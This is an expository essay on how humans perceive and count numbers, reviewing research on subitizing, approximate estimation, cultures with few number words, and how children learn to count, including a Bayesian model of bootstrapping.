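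Sara Cordes and colleagues had reported the opposite pattern in 2001. They asked adults to tap a key a given number of times, faster than they could count, and found that the spread in the number of taps grew in the same proportion for small numbers as for large ones. *Distinct Cerebral Pathways for Object Identity and Number in Human Infants* cites this as a sign that the approximate system covers small numbers too. Revkin and colleagues suggest that both systems can handle small numbers, and that the exact one takes over when people see several objects at once.

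So their experiment counts strongly against one single-system theory, in which Weber's law applies with the same fraction from one upwards. They concede that a single system could have a much smaller fraction below five, but they think this theory would be hard to distinguish from one in which small numbers get special treatment.

### Pointers to objects

Lana Trick and Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a separate mechanism in 1994. They held that early vision has about four "visual indexes", each of which works like a finger pointing at an object and keeps track of it without recording its colour or shape. According to Pelland's account of the theory, subitizing takes two steps. Vision assigns an index to every object at once, and the person then matches the indexes to number words in order, starting from "one". The second step explains why three dots take slightly longer than two. If there are more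 objects than indexes, the person has to move attention from one object to the next and count.

The main evidence comes from tasks in which people track moving objects. Several identical shapes appear on a screen, a few flash to mark them as targets, and then they all move at random. When they stop, people can usually pick out the targets if there were no more than four. This works even if a target changes colour or turns into a different kind of object along the way. But people lose track of a target if it shrinks to nothing at one side of a barrier and grows back at the other, which objects passing behind a barrier don't do.

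If tracking and subitizing use the same indexes, doing both at once should leave fewer for each. In 2011, Chesney and Haladjian found that the more objects people had to track, the fewer dots they could subitize. Subitizing fails when objects are hard to separate. People can't subitize concentric circles, which share a centre, or Os scattered among Qs.

These results are good evidence that subitizing depends on picking out separate objects and shares a limit with tracking. They also distinguish subitizing from counting, but less clearly from estimation, because a system that estimates fifty dots may also begin by picking out objects, only less precisely.

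Experiments on attention have led researchers to opposite conclusions about whether one mechanism handles both small and large numbers. Distracting tasks impair subitizing, which contradicts Trick and Pylyshyn's view that vision assigns the indexes before attention comes into play. In *Modulating Attentional Load Affects Numerosity Estimation*, Vetter, Butterworth and Bahrami (2008) gave people a second task to do while they named the number of items. When that task demanded more attention, accuracy fell severely for small numbers and also fell for larger ones, so Vetter and colleagues concluded that a single mechanism handles both. In another 2008 experiment, people compared the arms of a cross while dots appeared without warning, and they judged the number of dots accurately only when there were one or two. But Burr, Turi and Anobile (2010) found the difference stated in their title, *Subitizing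 but not estimation of numerosity requires attentional resources*, which favours two mechanisms.

Pelland defends the indexes by arguing that the critics confuse a person's attention to a task with the automatic picking out of objects that the task triggers. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a loss of accuracy under distraction no longer counts against it. The claim that subitizing needs no attention at all looks wrong, but the attention experiments don't settle whether subitizing has its own mechanism.

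### One system with limited information

In 2020 Samuel Cheyette and Steven Piantadosi showed mathematically that a single system could be exact for small numbers and approximate for large ones. They made three assumptions. The first is that people need small numbers far more often than large ones. In speech and everyday life, the frequency of a number *n* is roughly proportional to 1/*n*², so seven comes up about 1/49 as often as one. The second is that the system minimizes its average squared error, with common numbers weighted more heavily. The third is that a glance supplies only a limited amount of information.

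They measure information in bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. A rare event takes more bits to specify than a common one. If *P*(*n*) is the frequency of *n*, representing *n* exactly takes log₂(1/*P*(*n*)) bits. If frequencies are proportional to 1/*n*², this is 0.7 bits for one, 2.7 for two, 3.9 for three, 4.7 for four, 5.4 for five and 9.4 for twenty. A system with room for four bits can therefore be certain about three items but not about five.

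When the bits run out, the best it can do is to spread its belief over several nearby numbers. Cheyette and Piantadosi derived the best possible spread. The chance of perceiving *n* items as *k* is

*Q*(*k* | *n*) ∝ *P*(*k*) · exp(−*P*(*n*)(*n* − *k*)² / λₙ)

where λₙ is a number chosen for each *n* so that the answer stays within the limit. The exponential part is a bell curve centred on the true number. Its width is proportional to 1/√*P*(*n*), and since *P*(*n*) is proportional to 1/*n*², the width grows in proportion to *n*. This is Weber's law, which they derived without having assumed it. The factor *P*(*k*) pulls estimates towards smaller, more common numbers, which would explain why people tend to underestimate large sets.

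Cheyette and Piantadosi tested the model in four online experiments, each with 100 people after excluding the ten least accurate. Participants saw 1 to 15 dots and typed the number. In three experiments the dots stayed on the screen for between 40 and 640 milliseconds, and in the fourth their contrast with the background varied. From the first experiment, the researchers estimated that people take in about 49 bits a second up to a limit of about 4.2 bits, which they equate with a subitizing range of about four.

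With a limit of 4.2 bits, the formula predicts correct answers every time up to three dots, about 91% of the time at four, 73% at five and a little over half the time at six. Accuracy drops more abruptly after three than any single Weber fraction would predict. The 91% at four is somewhat below the near-perfect scores in Revkin's experiment, but those participants had more practice and knew that the number would never exceed eight. Estimated limits for different people ranged from 2.8 bits, enough for two dots, to 5.7, enough for five and nearly six.

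Under the model, a display of 40 milliseconds at 49 bits a second supplies about two bits, enough to be sure of one dot but not of two. People should therefore make mistakes even with small sets, which a fixed set of four pointers does not obviously predict. They did make mistakes, and their error grew with the number of dots, starting from the smallest sets. When the display lasted longer, people again judged small sets exactly. A defender of the pointers could say that vision needs time to assign them, but would then have to explain why errors grow in this particular way.

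The new model scored 3,076 points better than a plain version of Weber's law and 768 points better than a version that allowed for viewing time, on a standard measure that penalises extra adjustable parameters. Cheyette and Piantadosi treated a difference of ten points as strong evidence. Neither of the other models had two systems, so the comparison shows that one system can account for the data well but leaves open whether two would do better.

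The derivation shows that a sharp break in behaviour does not by itself prove that two mechanisms are at work, because a single mechanism can behave very differently on either side of a limit. Cheyette and Piantadosi give the example of an animal's gait, which changes abruptly as the animal speeds up, as when a horse goes from a walk to a trot on the same four legs.

### Memory for places

The 2020 model starts from the number of dots and does not explain how vision gets that number from a scene. *Limited Information-Processing Capacity in Vision Explains Number Psychophysics* (Cheyette, Wu and Piantadosi, 2024) places the limit at an earlier stage, when vision records where the objects are. In this model, the sense of number comes from adding up estimates of whether each place contains an object.

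In one experiment, people saw a seven-by-seven grid with 1 to 15 cells filled in, for 50, 150 or 450 milliseconds. One group then saw the grid again with a single cell changed and had to click on that cell. Another group typed how many cells had been filled. The first task doesn't involve number, but the model fitted both tasks with almost the same capacity. At 150 milliseconds, for example, the capacity was 22.5 bits for location and 23.4 bits for number.

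The model's assumptions explain why these figures would put the limit near four. There are 49 ways to fill one cell of the grid but 211,876 ways to fill four, so recording the scene takes much more information with each extra object. An exact record takes about 18 bits for three filled cells, 22 for four and 26 for five. People's capacity was 18 to 19 bits when the display lasted 50 milliseconds, 22 to 23 at 150 and 28 at 450, enough for about three, four and five cells. At the shortest display, people did worse with small sets than the model predicted, perhaps because some of them blinked.

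In a third experiment, the same 100 people did both tasks. Those who were better at remembering places also tended to be better at estimating number, with a correlation of 0.63. This was about as strong as the correlation of 0.61 between two versions of the memory task, one in which a cell filled in and one in which a cell emptied. Differences in attention and effort could explain some of the link between memory and estimation, but the correlation was still 0.51 among the more accurate half of the participants.

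This seems to conflict with Revkin's finding that the subitizing range was unrelated to accuracy with large numbers. Cheyette and colleagues reply that, in their model, extra capacity widens the subitizing range much more than it improves the Weber fraction, so range and accuracy need not rise together. That is reasonable, and easier to accept because Revkin's study had few participants. They also say that Revkin used a different kind of memory test, in which an object might change colour, but participants in that study compared sets of dots and named how many there were.

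Results from infants are harder to explain with a single system. When babies watched someone put crackers into two containers, they crawled to the one with more if the choice was between one and two crackers, or two and three. They showed no preference between two and four, or three and six, although they can tell large sets apart at the same 1:2 ratio. Many psychologists take this as evidence of two systems, one for small numbers and one for large. Cheyette and colleagues found that a single system with low capacity would produce much the same results, since telling two from four takes more information than telling one from two.

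They still propose two systems rather than one. They say that the system for picking out objects feeds the system for number, and that the first causes both the exactness and the errors. They describe their model, which is close to Trick and Pylyshyn's, as an extension of the visual indexes, with a limited supply of information instead of a fixed number of pointers.

Other researchers still separate the two abilities. *On the functional independence of numerical acuity and visual working memory* argues that the sense of number and short-term visual memory are distinct, while acknowledging that brain imaging has linked both to the same part of the parietal cortex. *Adaptation biases the parallel perception of subitized numerosities* reports that adaptation alters how people see even subitized numbers. In adaptation, people who have just looked at many items see the next set as smaller than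 it is. That result is hard to explain if people simply read off how many pointers are in use, because the previous display should not change the total.

### Neurons that prefer a number

Behaviour alone may not show how many mechanisms there are, so some researchers have recorded brain activity directly. Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct neuronal representation of small and large numbers*, recorded from 801 neurons in 17 people with epilepsy. Doctors had placed electrodes in these patients' medial temporal lobes, a region important for memory, to find where their seizures began. The patients saw zero to nine dots for half a second and then said whether the number was even or odd. Their errors began to rise at about 3.7 dots, and their response times at about 3.6.

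Of the 801 neurons, 121 responded to number. Each fired most for a preferred number and less for numbers further from it. Neurons that preferred zero to three were about equally selective, and they fired below their resting rate when the patient saw a number they didn't prefer. Neurons that preferred four or more didn't show this suppression, and the range of numbers that excited them widened steadily as the preferred number rose. When Kutter and colleagues looked for the boundary that best separated small from large numbers in the activity, one method put it between three and four, and two others put it between four and five.

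Kutter and colleagues reasoned that a single mechanism would produce a continuous code, and they conclude that the brain has two. But the single system that Cheyette and Piantadosi propose is also precise up to about four and then less precise in proportion to the number. One would expect neurons in such a system to have about the tuning widths that Kutter and colleagues measured, and to show a boundary near four.

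The suppression is better evidence for a second mechanism, because the information model does not require it. Kutter and colleagues think it comes from neurons that inhibit their neighbours, which would sharpen the response to small numbers. They also suggest that the subitizing system may enhance estimation for small numbers instead of replacing it. If so, the choice between describing the brain as having two systems or one system with a sharpening step only for small sets is partly a matter of description. An experiment could still test whether the sharpening is a separate mechanism by checking whether it disappears when people attend to something else. Kutter and colleagues propose a similar experiment.

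Their findings on zero are a further reason for caution about inferring a distinct mechanism from a distinct code, because by that reasoning zero would need a third mechanism. The neurons coded an empty display so differently from the other small numbers that Kutter and colleagues left it out when they looked for the boundary. In a later paper, *Single-neuron representation of nonsymbolic and symbolic number zero* (2024), they report that the code for empty sets is distinct but still lies on the same number line as the rest.

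Evidence from other recordings is mixed. *Topographic numerosity maps cover subitizing and estimation ranges* used brain imaging and found that the same six regions of the cortex respond to both small and large numbers. But imaging pools the activity of many neurons, so it could miss two separate mechanisms that share a region. Fornaciai and Park (2017), in *Distinct Neural Signatures for Very Small and Very Large Numerosities*, measured electrical activity at the scalp and argued for several mechanisms. However, they compared one to four dots with very crowded displays, in which the dots begin to merge into a texture, so their result can't show what happens between four and five.

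The evidence rules out plain Weber's law for small sets of dots and supports some link between subitizing and the ability to keep track of objects. It does not show whether there is a separate subitizing mechanism or a single system that reaches its limit. Recordings from single neurons come closest to settling this, but they cover only one part of the brain, and nobody yet knows whether the rest works the same way.

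### What more capacity would buy

If the one-system account is right, the limit near four is a matter of scale, and a brain with more capacity would subitize larger sets. In the 2020 model, doubling the range takes only two more bits. Vision needs many more bits if it also has to record where everything is. Recording 20 filled cells exactly on the seven-by-seven grid would take about 54 bits, nearly twice what people managed in 450 milliseconds. Under either model, some sets are too large to see exactly at any finite capacity.

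Counting deals with one item at a time, so a larger set takes longer but doesn't require seeing more items at once. Extra time helps only if a person can move from item to item. Pelland describes experiments, first done in 1976, in which a flashgun lit a set of white disks in the dark and left an afterimage that lasted up to a minute. An afterimage moves with the eyes, so people couldn't look at the disks in turn. They could easily say how many disks there were when there were up to four, but they made many mistakes with more, even when they had the whole minute.

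## Adults who have no words for exact numbers

The people who tried to count afterimages had learned to count as children but had no way to use the skill. To find out whether a normal adult brain counts exactly without a learned procedure, researchers have studied people whose languages have few or no number words. Much of the argument concerns the Pirahã, hunter-gatherers who live in small villages along the Maici River in the Brazilian Amazon.

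In *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (2004), the psychologist Peter Gordon translated the Pirahã words *hói* and *hoí* as roughly "one" and "two", and reported that speakers called larger quantities "many". In *Number as a cognitive technology* (2008), Frank, Everett and colleagues put spools of thread on a table one at a time, and every speaker called the first spool *hói*. But when they started with ten spools and took them away one at a time, speakers used *hói* for as many as six. The word seems to mean something like "few" rather than "one", so Pirahã apparently has no word even for exactly one.

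### Rows of batteries and balloons

Gordon laid out objects on one side of a stick and asked people to put the same number of batteries on the other side. With an evenly spaced row in full view, they were right about three quarters of the time, even for the longest rows. When they saw the objects for only a second, their accuracy fell steadily from three objects upwards. In another task, Gordon showed them some nuts for about eight seconds, put the nuts into a can, and took them out one by one, asking after each whether the can was empty. They made more mistakes as the number of nuts grew, even among the smallest numbers.

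Only seven people took part, and most of the data came from four men. But their mistakes formed a clear pattern. In the matching tasks, the average answer was close to the right number, and above three the spread of answers was about 0.15 of the right number, about the same as for college students who estimate. So the participants were trying to get the number right, using the approximate number system. Gordon concluded that people without number words cannot represent even four or five exactly, and he called this a rare case of a language determining what its speakers can think.

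That conclusion depends heavily on the visible row. Someone who forgets how many nuts went into a can may just have a poor way of remembering quantities. But when both rows are in view, a person can match them by putting one battery opposite each object, without remembering or even knowing the number.

Frank and colleagues repeated the matching tasks with 14 adults, who used balloons to match spools of thread. They also changed the can task, dropping spools one at a time into an opaque cup and asking for the same number of balloons. Caleb Everett and Keren Madora then gave three of the tasks to 14 other Pirahã adults, and Everett compared the results in *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition* (2013).

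| Task | Correct trials, Frank and colleagues | Correct trials, Everett and Madora |
|---|---|---|
| Even row, in view | 54 of 56 | 32 of 56 |
| Row in uneven groups, in view | 50 of 56 | not used |
| Row at a right angle to the balloons | 24 of 56 | 24 of 56 |
| Row shown, then hidden | 24 of 56 | 24 of 56 |
| Spools dropped into a cup | 12 of 36 | not used |

The studies found similar results on the harder tasks but not on the easiest one. Frank and colleagues suspect that Gordon's batteries rolled about on an uneven surface. That can't explain the result of Everett and Madora, who used spools and balloons on a table.

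Everett thinks the difference arose because Madora, a linguist, had lived in the village where Frank's team worked and had taught people there to count, using number words she had invented. He admits he can't be certain of this. Edward Gibson, who worked on the 2008 study, has a laboratory at MIT, which replies in *The relationship between culture and cognition / language* that none of the participants knew any number words and that all of them estimated when they had to remember a quantity. This is a good reason to doubt that they had learned to count. But Madora's lessons also included tasks with quantities, like those she had helped Gordon develop, so the lessons may have taught people to pair objects, which is all they need to do to match a visible row.

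Gibson's laboratory suspects that the participants in the other two studies thought a roughly equal row was enough. Everett replies that if people had misunderstood the task, their errors would not have grown so steadily in proportion to the number. That rules out random answers, but a person who thought the task was to put down about as many balloons would make the same errors. In one of his own tests, Everett stamped on the ground a number of times and asked ten people to do the same. For two stamps, their average answer was 3.75. People without number words handle two objects accurately in the other tasks, so these participants may well have misunderstood what they were supposed to copy.

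The successes are stronger evidence than the failures, because people can get a row wrong for many reasons but are unlikely to match 54 rows out of 56 by accident. So at least some Pirahã adults can match large sets exactly without number words, perhaps with the help of earlier lessons. In all three studies, they estimated when they had to remember the quantity.

### Number words without a counting routine

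The Mundurukú, about 7,000 people in the Brazilian state of Pará, have number words up to five. In *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004) tested 55 of them and ten French speakers. The Mundurukú word for five means something like "a handful", and the Mundurukú used it for anything from five to nine dots. When they saw five dots, they used it only 28% of the time.

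The Mundurukú did almost as well as French speakers with large approximate quantities. When they compared sets of 20 to 80 dots, their Weber fraction was 0.17, against 0.12 for the French. When they watched two sets of dots go into a can and compared the total with a third set, they were as precise as the French.

In exact subtraction, however, the Mundurukú did worse with larger numbers. Participants saw up to eight dots, saw some or all of them removed, and pointed to a picture showing whether none, one or two remained. The Mundurukú were nearly always right when there were fewer than four dots at the start. With eight, they were right 49.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. The French speakers did almost as well with larger numbers as with smaller ones.

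Estimation alone would produce a score close to that. Suppose a person estimates both quantities with a Weber fraction of 0.17, subtracts one estimate from the other and picks the nearest of the three answers. If the three answers are equally common, this person will be right about 48% of the time when starting from eight dots and 72% of the time when starting from three. The Mundurukú did much better than 72% when starting from three dots, presumably because people can see such small numbers exactly.

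Pica and colleagues concluded that the Mundurukú lack a fast counting routine, and that this matters more than their shortage of number words. The Mundurukú have a word for five but did not use it to mean exactly five. Some could count dots slowly when asked, by matching them to their fingers and toes, but they rarely did so. Counting requires a fixed list of words or body parts and the habit of pairing each object with the next item on the list.

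### People surrounded by numbers

Perhaps the Pirahã and the Mundurukú have little reason to care whether there are seven things or eight. The Pirahã, for instance, don't use money or units of measurement, and don't keep track of people's ages. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues tested this possibility in 2011 with homesigners in Nicaragua, deaf adults who have learned neither a spoken language nor a conventional sign language and communicate with their own gestures. They live among people who count, and handle money, but have no count list.

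The homesigners held up fingers to show how many things they had seen. For larger sets, the number of fingers was often only about right, and they had similar trouble matching one set to another. So living in a society that uses numbers isn't enough to teach a person to count exactly. However, homesigners lack any shared language, not just number words, so their errors don't show which part of language matters for exact counting.

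Fingers work well for counting when people share a system for using them. In *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026) tested twelve speakers of Awetý, which has exactly twenty number words. Many of these words describe a count on the body. The expression for ten means "our hands are complete", and the one for twenty means "our feet are complete". The speakers matched rows of up to twenty blocks correctly about 96% of the time. They also had to put out one block for each knock in a series, which requires memory, and got the number right about nine times in ten. Speakers of Brazilian Portuguese scored slightly higher, but the difference was too small to be reliable with so few people. All the Awetý speakers knew at least one other language, which may have helped them.

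### Where each person's exact numbers stop

Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, avoided comparisons between cultures by testing 30 adults from one people, the Tsimane' of Bolivia. Their language has number words up to a hundred, but some adults know far fewer of them than others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Counting Ability May Emerge From the "Cognitive Technology" of Number Words* describes the procedure. Half of the participants could count only to some number between 6 and 20, and the other half could count past 40. Each participant saw a row of pebbles and tried to make another with the same number, either alongside the first or at a right angle to it. The researchers added pebbles after a correct answer and removed some after a mistake, which kept the task close to each person's limit.

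When the rows lay side by side, the people who could count past 40 made no mistakes. The others were right about 70% of the time with more than five pebbles. With the rows at a right angle, those who could count past 40 became less accurate with more than 28 pebbles, and the others lost track somewhere between 7 and 11. Pitt and colleagues used a statistical model to find where each person switched from exact matching to estimating, which was at or below the highest number the person could count to.

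People who know more number words may also have had more schooling or more practice with tasks like this one. The weaker counters' mistakes in matching side-by-side rows, which requires no counting, suggest that such differences played a part. But if schooling and practice explained everything, we would expect some people to match exactly beyond the end of their own count list, and Pitt and colleagues found no sign of that. The study is small, but this finding is the best evidence that adults need a count list to keep large exact numbers in mind. The list need not consist of words. Gibson told Trafton, a writer at MIT, that fingers could serve as the list, as long as a person has some independent way of representing the numbers.

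### English speakers who can't count silently

Frank and his colleagues also did the reverse experiment, in which they stopped people who could count from counting. They published a first version as *Language as a Cognitive Technology* (Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson, 2008) and a full account in 2012. English speakers did the matching tasks while repeating aloud the speech they were hearing, which makes it very hard to say numbers in one's head. They could still match a visible row, but when they had to remember a quantity, they made errors much like those of the Pirahã, with a wider spread for larger numbers.

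Any second task might make people careless, so the researchers also tested an equally difficult task that didn't involve words. It did not have the same effect. Verbal interference impaired performance most while people were taking in the quantity, which is when they would normally count.

This experiment weakens Gordon's argument. An English speaker who is repeating someone else's speech still knows what seven is and that it differs from eight. If such a person makes the same errors as a Pirahã speaker, the errors alone can't show whether the Pirahã have the concept.

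### Whether words create the concept or help people remember

Gordon thinks people get the idea of an exact large quantity from number words. Frank and colleagues regard the words as a tool, like alphabetic writing, that lets people store a quantity and take it from one place or time to another. The tool view explains why the Pirahã can match a row they can see but not a hidden one, and why English speakers do worse when they can't use number words.

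But the tool view does not imply that people without number words can already think of exactly seven things, and Frank and colleagues say their experiments don't show this. To match a visible row, a person has to know that one balloon goes with one spool, and that an extra or missing balloon spoils the match. The person doesn't need any idea of how many things are in the row.

The results with visible rows suggest that people without number words can grasp the idea that adding or removing one object changes how many there are. The Tsimane' results suggest that the idea of a particular large number, which a person can keep in mind when the objects are gone, depends on having a list of number words. Gibson worked on both studies, and their conclusions are compatible. Gordon seems to have been wrong about the first idea but may have been right about the second.

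### The same brain with an added procedure

People who estimate and people who count have brains of the same size. The clearest case is English speakers, who switch from exact numbers to estimates when the interfering speech starts and can count again when it stops. Their neurons stay the same while they lose and regain the use of a procedure, so estimating eight objects and counting them differ in mechanism. A language model's written steps may help it in a similar way.

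Pirahã adults have spent decades looking at groups of fish, people and canoes, and their estimates are still not exact. The homesigners have also had years of experience with money. Both groups lack a fixed count list and the practice of pairing its members with objects one at a time, and more experience of the kind they already have doesn't supply these. This weighs against the argument that a count list is just more data, and so one of the resources that scale covers. However, people with the same brains invented such lists.

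A new number word works for any set of that size, wherever the objects lie, unlike a new picture in the table of strokes. But a list of number words is finite, as the table is. When the researchers asked the Awetý speakers whether they could count beyond twenty in their own language, all said it was impossible. Tsimane' has a rule for building larger numbers, so eleven is "ten-one" and twelve is "ten-two", yet some adult speakers stop before twenty. Pairing objects with a memorised list makes a count exact, but counting without an upper limit requires a rule for producing the next number.

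## How children come to count without an upper limit

Children who grow up with a long list of number words learn to recite it well before they know what most of the words mean. In the United States, middle-class children can usually say the numbers up to about ten soon after they turn two. *Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood* gives the example of a girl of two and a half who counts her three crackers aloud. When her father asks how many she has, she says "one, two, three" again. When he asks her for two, she hands him all three.

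### Handing over a number of objects

The psychologist Karen Wynn measured this gap in studies from 1990 and 1992. She gave children a bowl of objects and asked for different numbers of them. According to Cheung (2025), this is still a popular way to assess what children know about number words.

Children can say how many objects there are without understanding the question, which is a problem for the more obvious test of simply asking them. *How Counting Represents Number* (Sarnecka and Carey, 2008) reports that many children reply with the last word of their count even though they don't understand how counting works. *Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles* (Le Corre and colleagues, 2006) reports that some do so even after a badly wrong count.

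When Wynn asked for one object, most two-and-a-half-year-olds gave her one. When she asked for two, three or more, most gave her a handful. *The development of language and abstract concepts* (Condry and Spelke, 2008) notes that the size of the handful did not depend on the number she asked for, although the children had just used the same words in counting. Some months later, children can reliably hand over two objects, and later still three. Psychologists call a child a "two-knower" if the child gives two objects when asked for "two", doesn't give two for every number, and fails with larger numbers.

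Two-knowers know something about larger numbers. Wynn found that children who didn't know exactly what "four" means still pointed to the picture with more balloons when she asked for four. They didn't do this when she asked for "blicket" balloons, so they seem to know that "four" has something to do with quantity.

After children learn "three", or sometimes "four", they begin to hand over five, six or any other number they can count to, and they do it by counting. This happens at about three and a half to four years old. They have learned to use the cardinal principle, the rule that the last word of a correct count gives the number of items in the set. If they were only linking each word to the sets they had heard it used for, we would expect them to learn "five" some months after "four", and then "six".

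Le Corre and colleagues found good evidence that a two-knower really doesn't know what "three" means, rather than understanding counting but finding the task too demanding. They compared the results with those of a task that makes different demands, and children came out at the same level in both.

### A list first and meanings later

In *Bootstrapping and the origins of concepts* (2004), Susan Carey explained the change by proposing that children start with two largely unrelated things. The first is the ability to keep track of about three objects at once, which lets a child store a small model of each number, such as a pair of items for "two", and check whether the objects in front of them match it one for one. The second is the memorised list of number words, which at first has an order but no meaning, like a counting-out rhyme.

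A child who knows "one", "two" and "three" can notice that each step along the counting list goes with one more object. Carey calls this a "wild analogy", because the order of words in a rhyme is very different from the sizes of sets. The child then generalises that if a word refers to sets of *n* objects, the next word refers to sets of *n* + 1. This gives every remaining word in the list a meaning.

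Carey calls this process bootstrapping and claims that it gives the child new representational resources (Carey, 2014). That would be a difference of kind, since the child could now think about exactly seven things and previously could not. Jerry Fodor had argued that no learning could do this, because a learner has to be able to state a hypothesis before testing it. Carey answers that the words come first and hold a place for concepts the child does not yet have.

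Other psychologists, including Rochel Gelman and Randy Gallistel, think children are born with a system that already counts without words and includes the successor function, so they only have to work out which spoken words go with it. Another view is that children learn number words by linking them to estimates from the approximate number system, which would make learning "ten" a kind of pattern recognition.

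*Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations* (Carey and Barner, 2019) describes an experiment that provides evidence against the estimation view. Researchers showed pairs of pictures to 60 children who had recently learned to count, and trained them to pick the picture with ten animals. The other picture showed 20 or 30. All the children learned to choose correctly. But when the researchers kept the same two numbers and changed the animals and their arrangement, the children chose correctly only about half the time. This happened even with 10 and 30, which children of that age can easily tell apart. They seem to have memorized which picture was "ten" without linking the word to a quantity.

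Carey and Barner also argue that estimates could not be the source of exact numbers even in principle. An estimate has no next value, just as there is no next length after two metres, so nothing in the estimation system corresponds to adding one. This argument is persuasive about where the rule of adding one comes from, but estimates could still help children in other ways, for instance in learning that "four" is more than "two".

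### Fran and Jan

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, accept for the sake of argument that children make Carey's inference, but deny that it could give a child the natural numbers. They imagine three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan, who can recite the numbers up to nine and know what "one", "two" and "three" mean. Both work out that the next word in the list means one more object.

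Fran goes on to learn ordinary English counting. A "diabolic parent" teaches Jan a system that starts again after nine, like the hours on a clock. Jan says "none" for ten cookies and "one" for eleven or twenty-one. She always follows the rule that she and Fran inferred, moving to the next word in her sequence whenever someone adds a cookie. But she has only ten numbers rather than the infinitely many natural numbers.

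Rips and colleagues argue that the twins aren't choosing between two sequences, since neither has yet heard the word after "nine". The rule is to go to the next word, and a memorised list has no next word after its last. This is their answer to the possible objection that any finite evidence fits many generalisations, and that children somehow choose the sensible one here as they do elsewhere.

They add that three restrictions would repair the inference. The sequence must have a first word that doesn't come after any other. Two different words must never have the same next word. And every word must be reachable by starting at the first and moving repeatedly to the next. But these are essentially the axioms that the mathematician Richard Dedekind used to define the natural numbers in 1888. A child who knew them would already have the concept that bootstrapping is supposed to explain.

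This objection seems right about counting without a limit, but it is weaker against Carey's account of the words the child has already memorised. Fran and Jan agree on every number up to nine, and both use the inference to learn that "seven" means exactly seven. Rips and colleagues allow that the inference might convince children that the numbers in their list are separate steps rather than points on a continuous scale. So Carey may have explained how a child who understands "three" comes to understand the words up to "nine", but not how the child gets past the end of the list.

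### A program that learns to count

Critics also complained that bootstrapping was too vague. *Bootstrapping in a language of thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2012) turned a version of it into a working computer model. The simulated learner is given number words paired with sets of objects, and has to find a rule that produces the right word for each set.

It builds rules from a small stock of parts:

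- tests for whether a set has exactly one, two or three items
- operations for taking an item out of a set and for combining or comparing sets
- the logical words "and", "or", "not" and "if"
- the ability to move forwards or backwards in the list of number words
- recursion

There are infinitely many ways to combine these parts. The learner compares them with Bayes' theorem, a formula for updating probabilities in the light of evidence:

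P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) × P(examples | rule)

The first factor on the right favours simple rules. Long rules start with a lower probability, and so do recursive ones, because the learner must keep track of all the unfinished steps when carrying them out. The second factor favours rules that fit the words the learner has heard. As examples accumulate, fit comes to matter more than simplicity.

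A learner at the three-word stage has a rule with a separate line for each number. If the set has one item, the word is "one"; if it has two, "two"; if it has three, "three"; otherwise there is no answer. The rule that eventually replaces it has only two lines:

- If the set has one item, the word is "one".
- Otherwise, remove an item, find the word for the items that are left, and take the next word in the list.

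Suppose the set consists of a cup, a spoon and a plate.

1. There is more than one item, so remove the cup. The answer will be the word after the one for the spoon and the plate.
2. There is still more than one item, so remove the spoon. The word for the spoon and the plate will be the one after the word for the plate alone.
3. The plate is a single item, so its word is "one".
4. The word for the spoon and the plate is therefore the one after "one", which is "two".
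5. The word for all three is the one after "two", which is "three".

Eight objects require more of the same steps. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that people keep track of these steps by pointing and counting aloud.

The training examples imitated the speech that children hear. The frequency of each number word came from recorded conversations with children aged 20 to 40 months. In the main simulation, the speaker used the right word 75% of the time and otherwise picked a word at random.

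With a list of ten words, a rule that gives the same word as the speaker gets a probability of 0.775 for that example (0.75, plus a tenth of the remaining 0.25). A rule that gives no word gets 0.1, and one that gives a different word gets 0.025. The learner leaves "seven" without a meaning at first because a wrong guess gets a lower probability than no guess.

We can also estimate when the learner should switch from the three-word rule to the recursive rule. This simulation penalized recursion by about 72 billion to one. Each time the speaker uses the right word for a set of four or more, the odds shift towards the recursive rule by a factor of 7.75. A wrong word shifts them back by a factor of 4. If we ignore the difference in the rules' lengths, it takes only about twenty examples of these larger sets, on average, to cancel the penalty. But adults rarely use large numbers when they talk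 to small children, so the learner has to wait to hear that many.

In the simulation, the learner first settled on a rule for "one", then added "two" and "three", and then switched to the recursive rule. Piantadosi and colleagues list the probabilities of some of the rules after 200 examples, which give these ratios:

| Rule | How many times less probable than the recursive rule |
|---|---|
| "one", "two" and "three" only | about 60,000 |
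| "one" and "two" only | about 200 million |
| "one" only | about 10¹⁹ |
| "one" for one item, "two" for any larger set | about 10²⁶ |

Only the learner's evidence changes between the first example and the last. A gradual increase in data therefore produces a sudden change of mechanism, from a short table to a rule that works for a set of any size, provided there are enough number words. This is the clearest case so far in which more of the same resource leads to a different procedure. It happens only because the learner could already form the recursive rule. A learner that could only link words to sets would use the same examples to add a fourth line to its table.

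### What was learned and what was built in

No single part in the list is the successor function. Piantadosi and colleagues also showed that their learner can reach systems other than the natural numbers. When they labelled sets as Jan's parent might, with "one" for six objects and "two" for seven, the learner ended up with a system that starts again after five, though only after they adjusted the search to try certain recursive rules more often. When they used one label for single objects and another for everything else, it quickly learned a distinction like the one between singular and plural. Given ordinary counting data, it rejected the repeating systems because they need longer rules and make wrong predictions for large sets.

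This answers one version of the objection from Rips and colleagues, but perhaps not the one they care about most. In Piantadosi's repeating system, the learner misuses a normal list of words, whereas in Jan's the list itself is circular. The simulated learner has an operation that supplies the next word, but it never learns that the next word will always be new. Piantadosi and colleagues admit this. They suggest that the same preference for simplicity would solve the problem, since it would be surprising if the next word were new fifty times in a row and then not the fifty-first time. That is plausible, but their model doesn't include this inference.

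The stages are also partly built in. Their order follows from the theory, but their timing depends on what the researchers put into the model. Without a special penalty for recursion, the learner switches to the recursive rule too early, roughly as soon as it knows "one". With a very large penalty, it spends a long time knowing exactly four number words. A wide range of penalties in between roughly reproduces children's stages, but the model can't predict when the switch will come. The researchers also report, from informal trials, that removing the tests for two and three items makes the switch earlier, and that adding tests for four and five can delay it.

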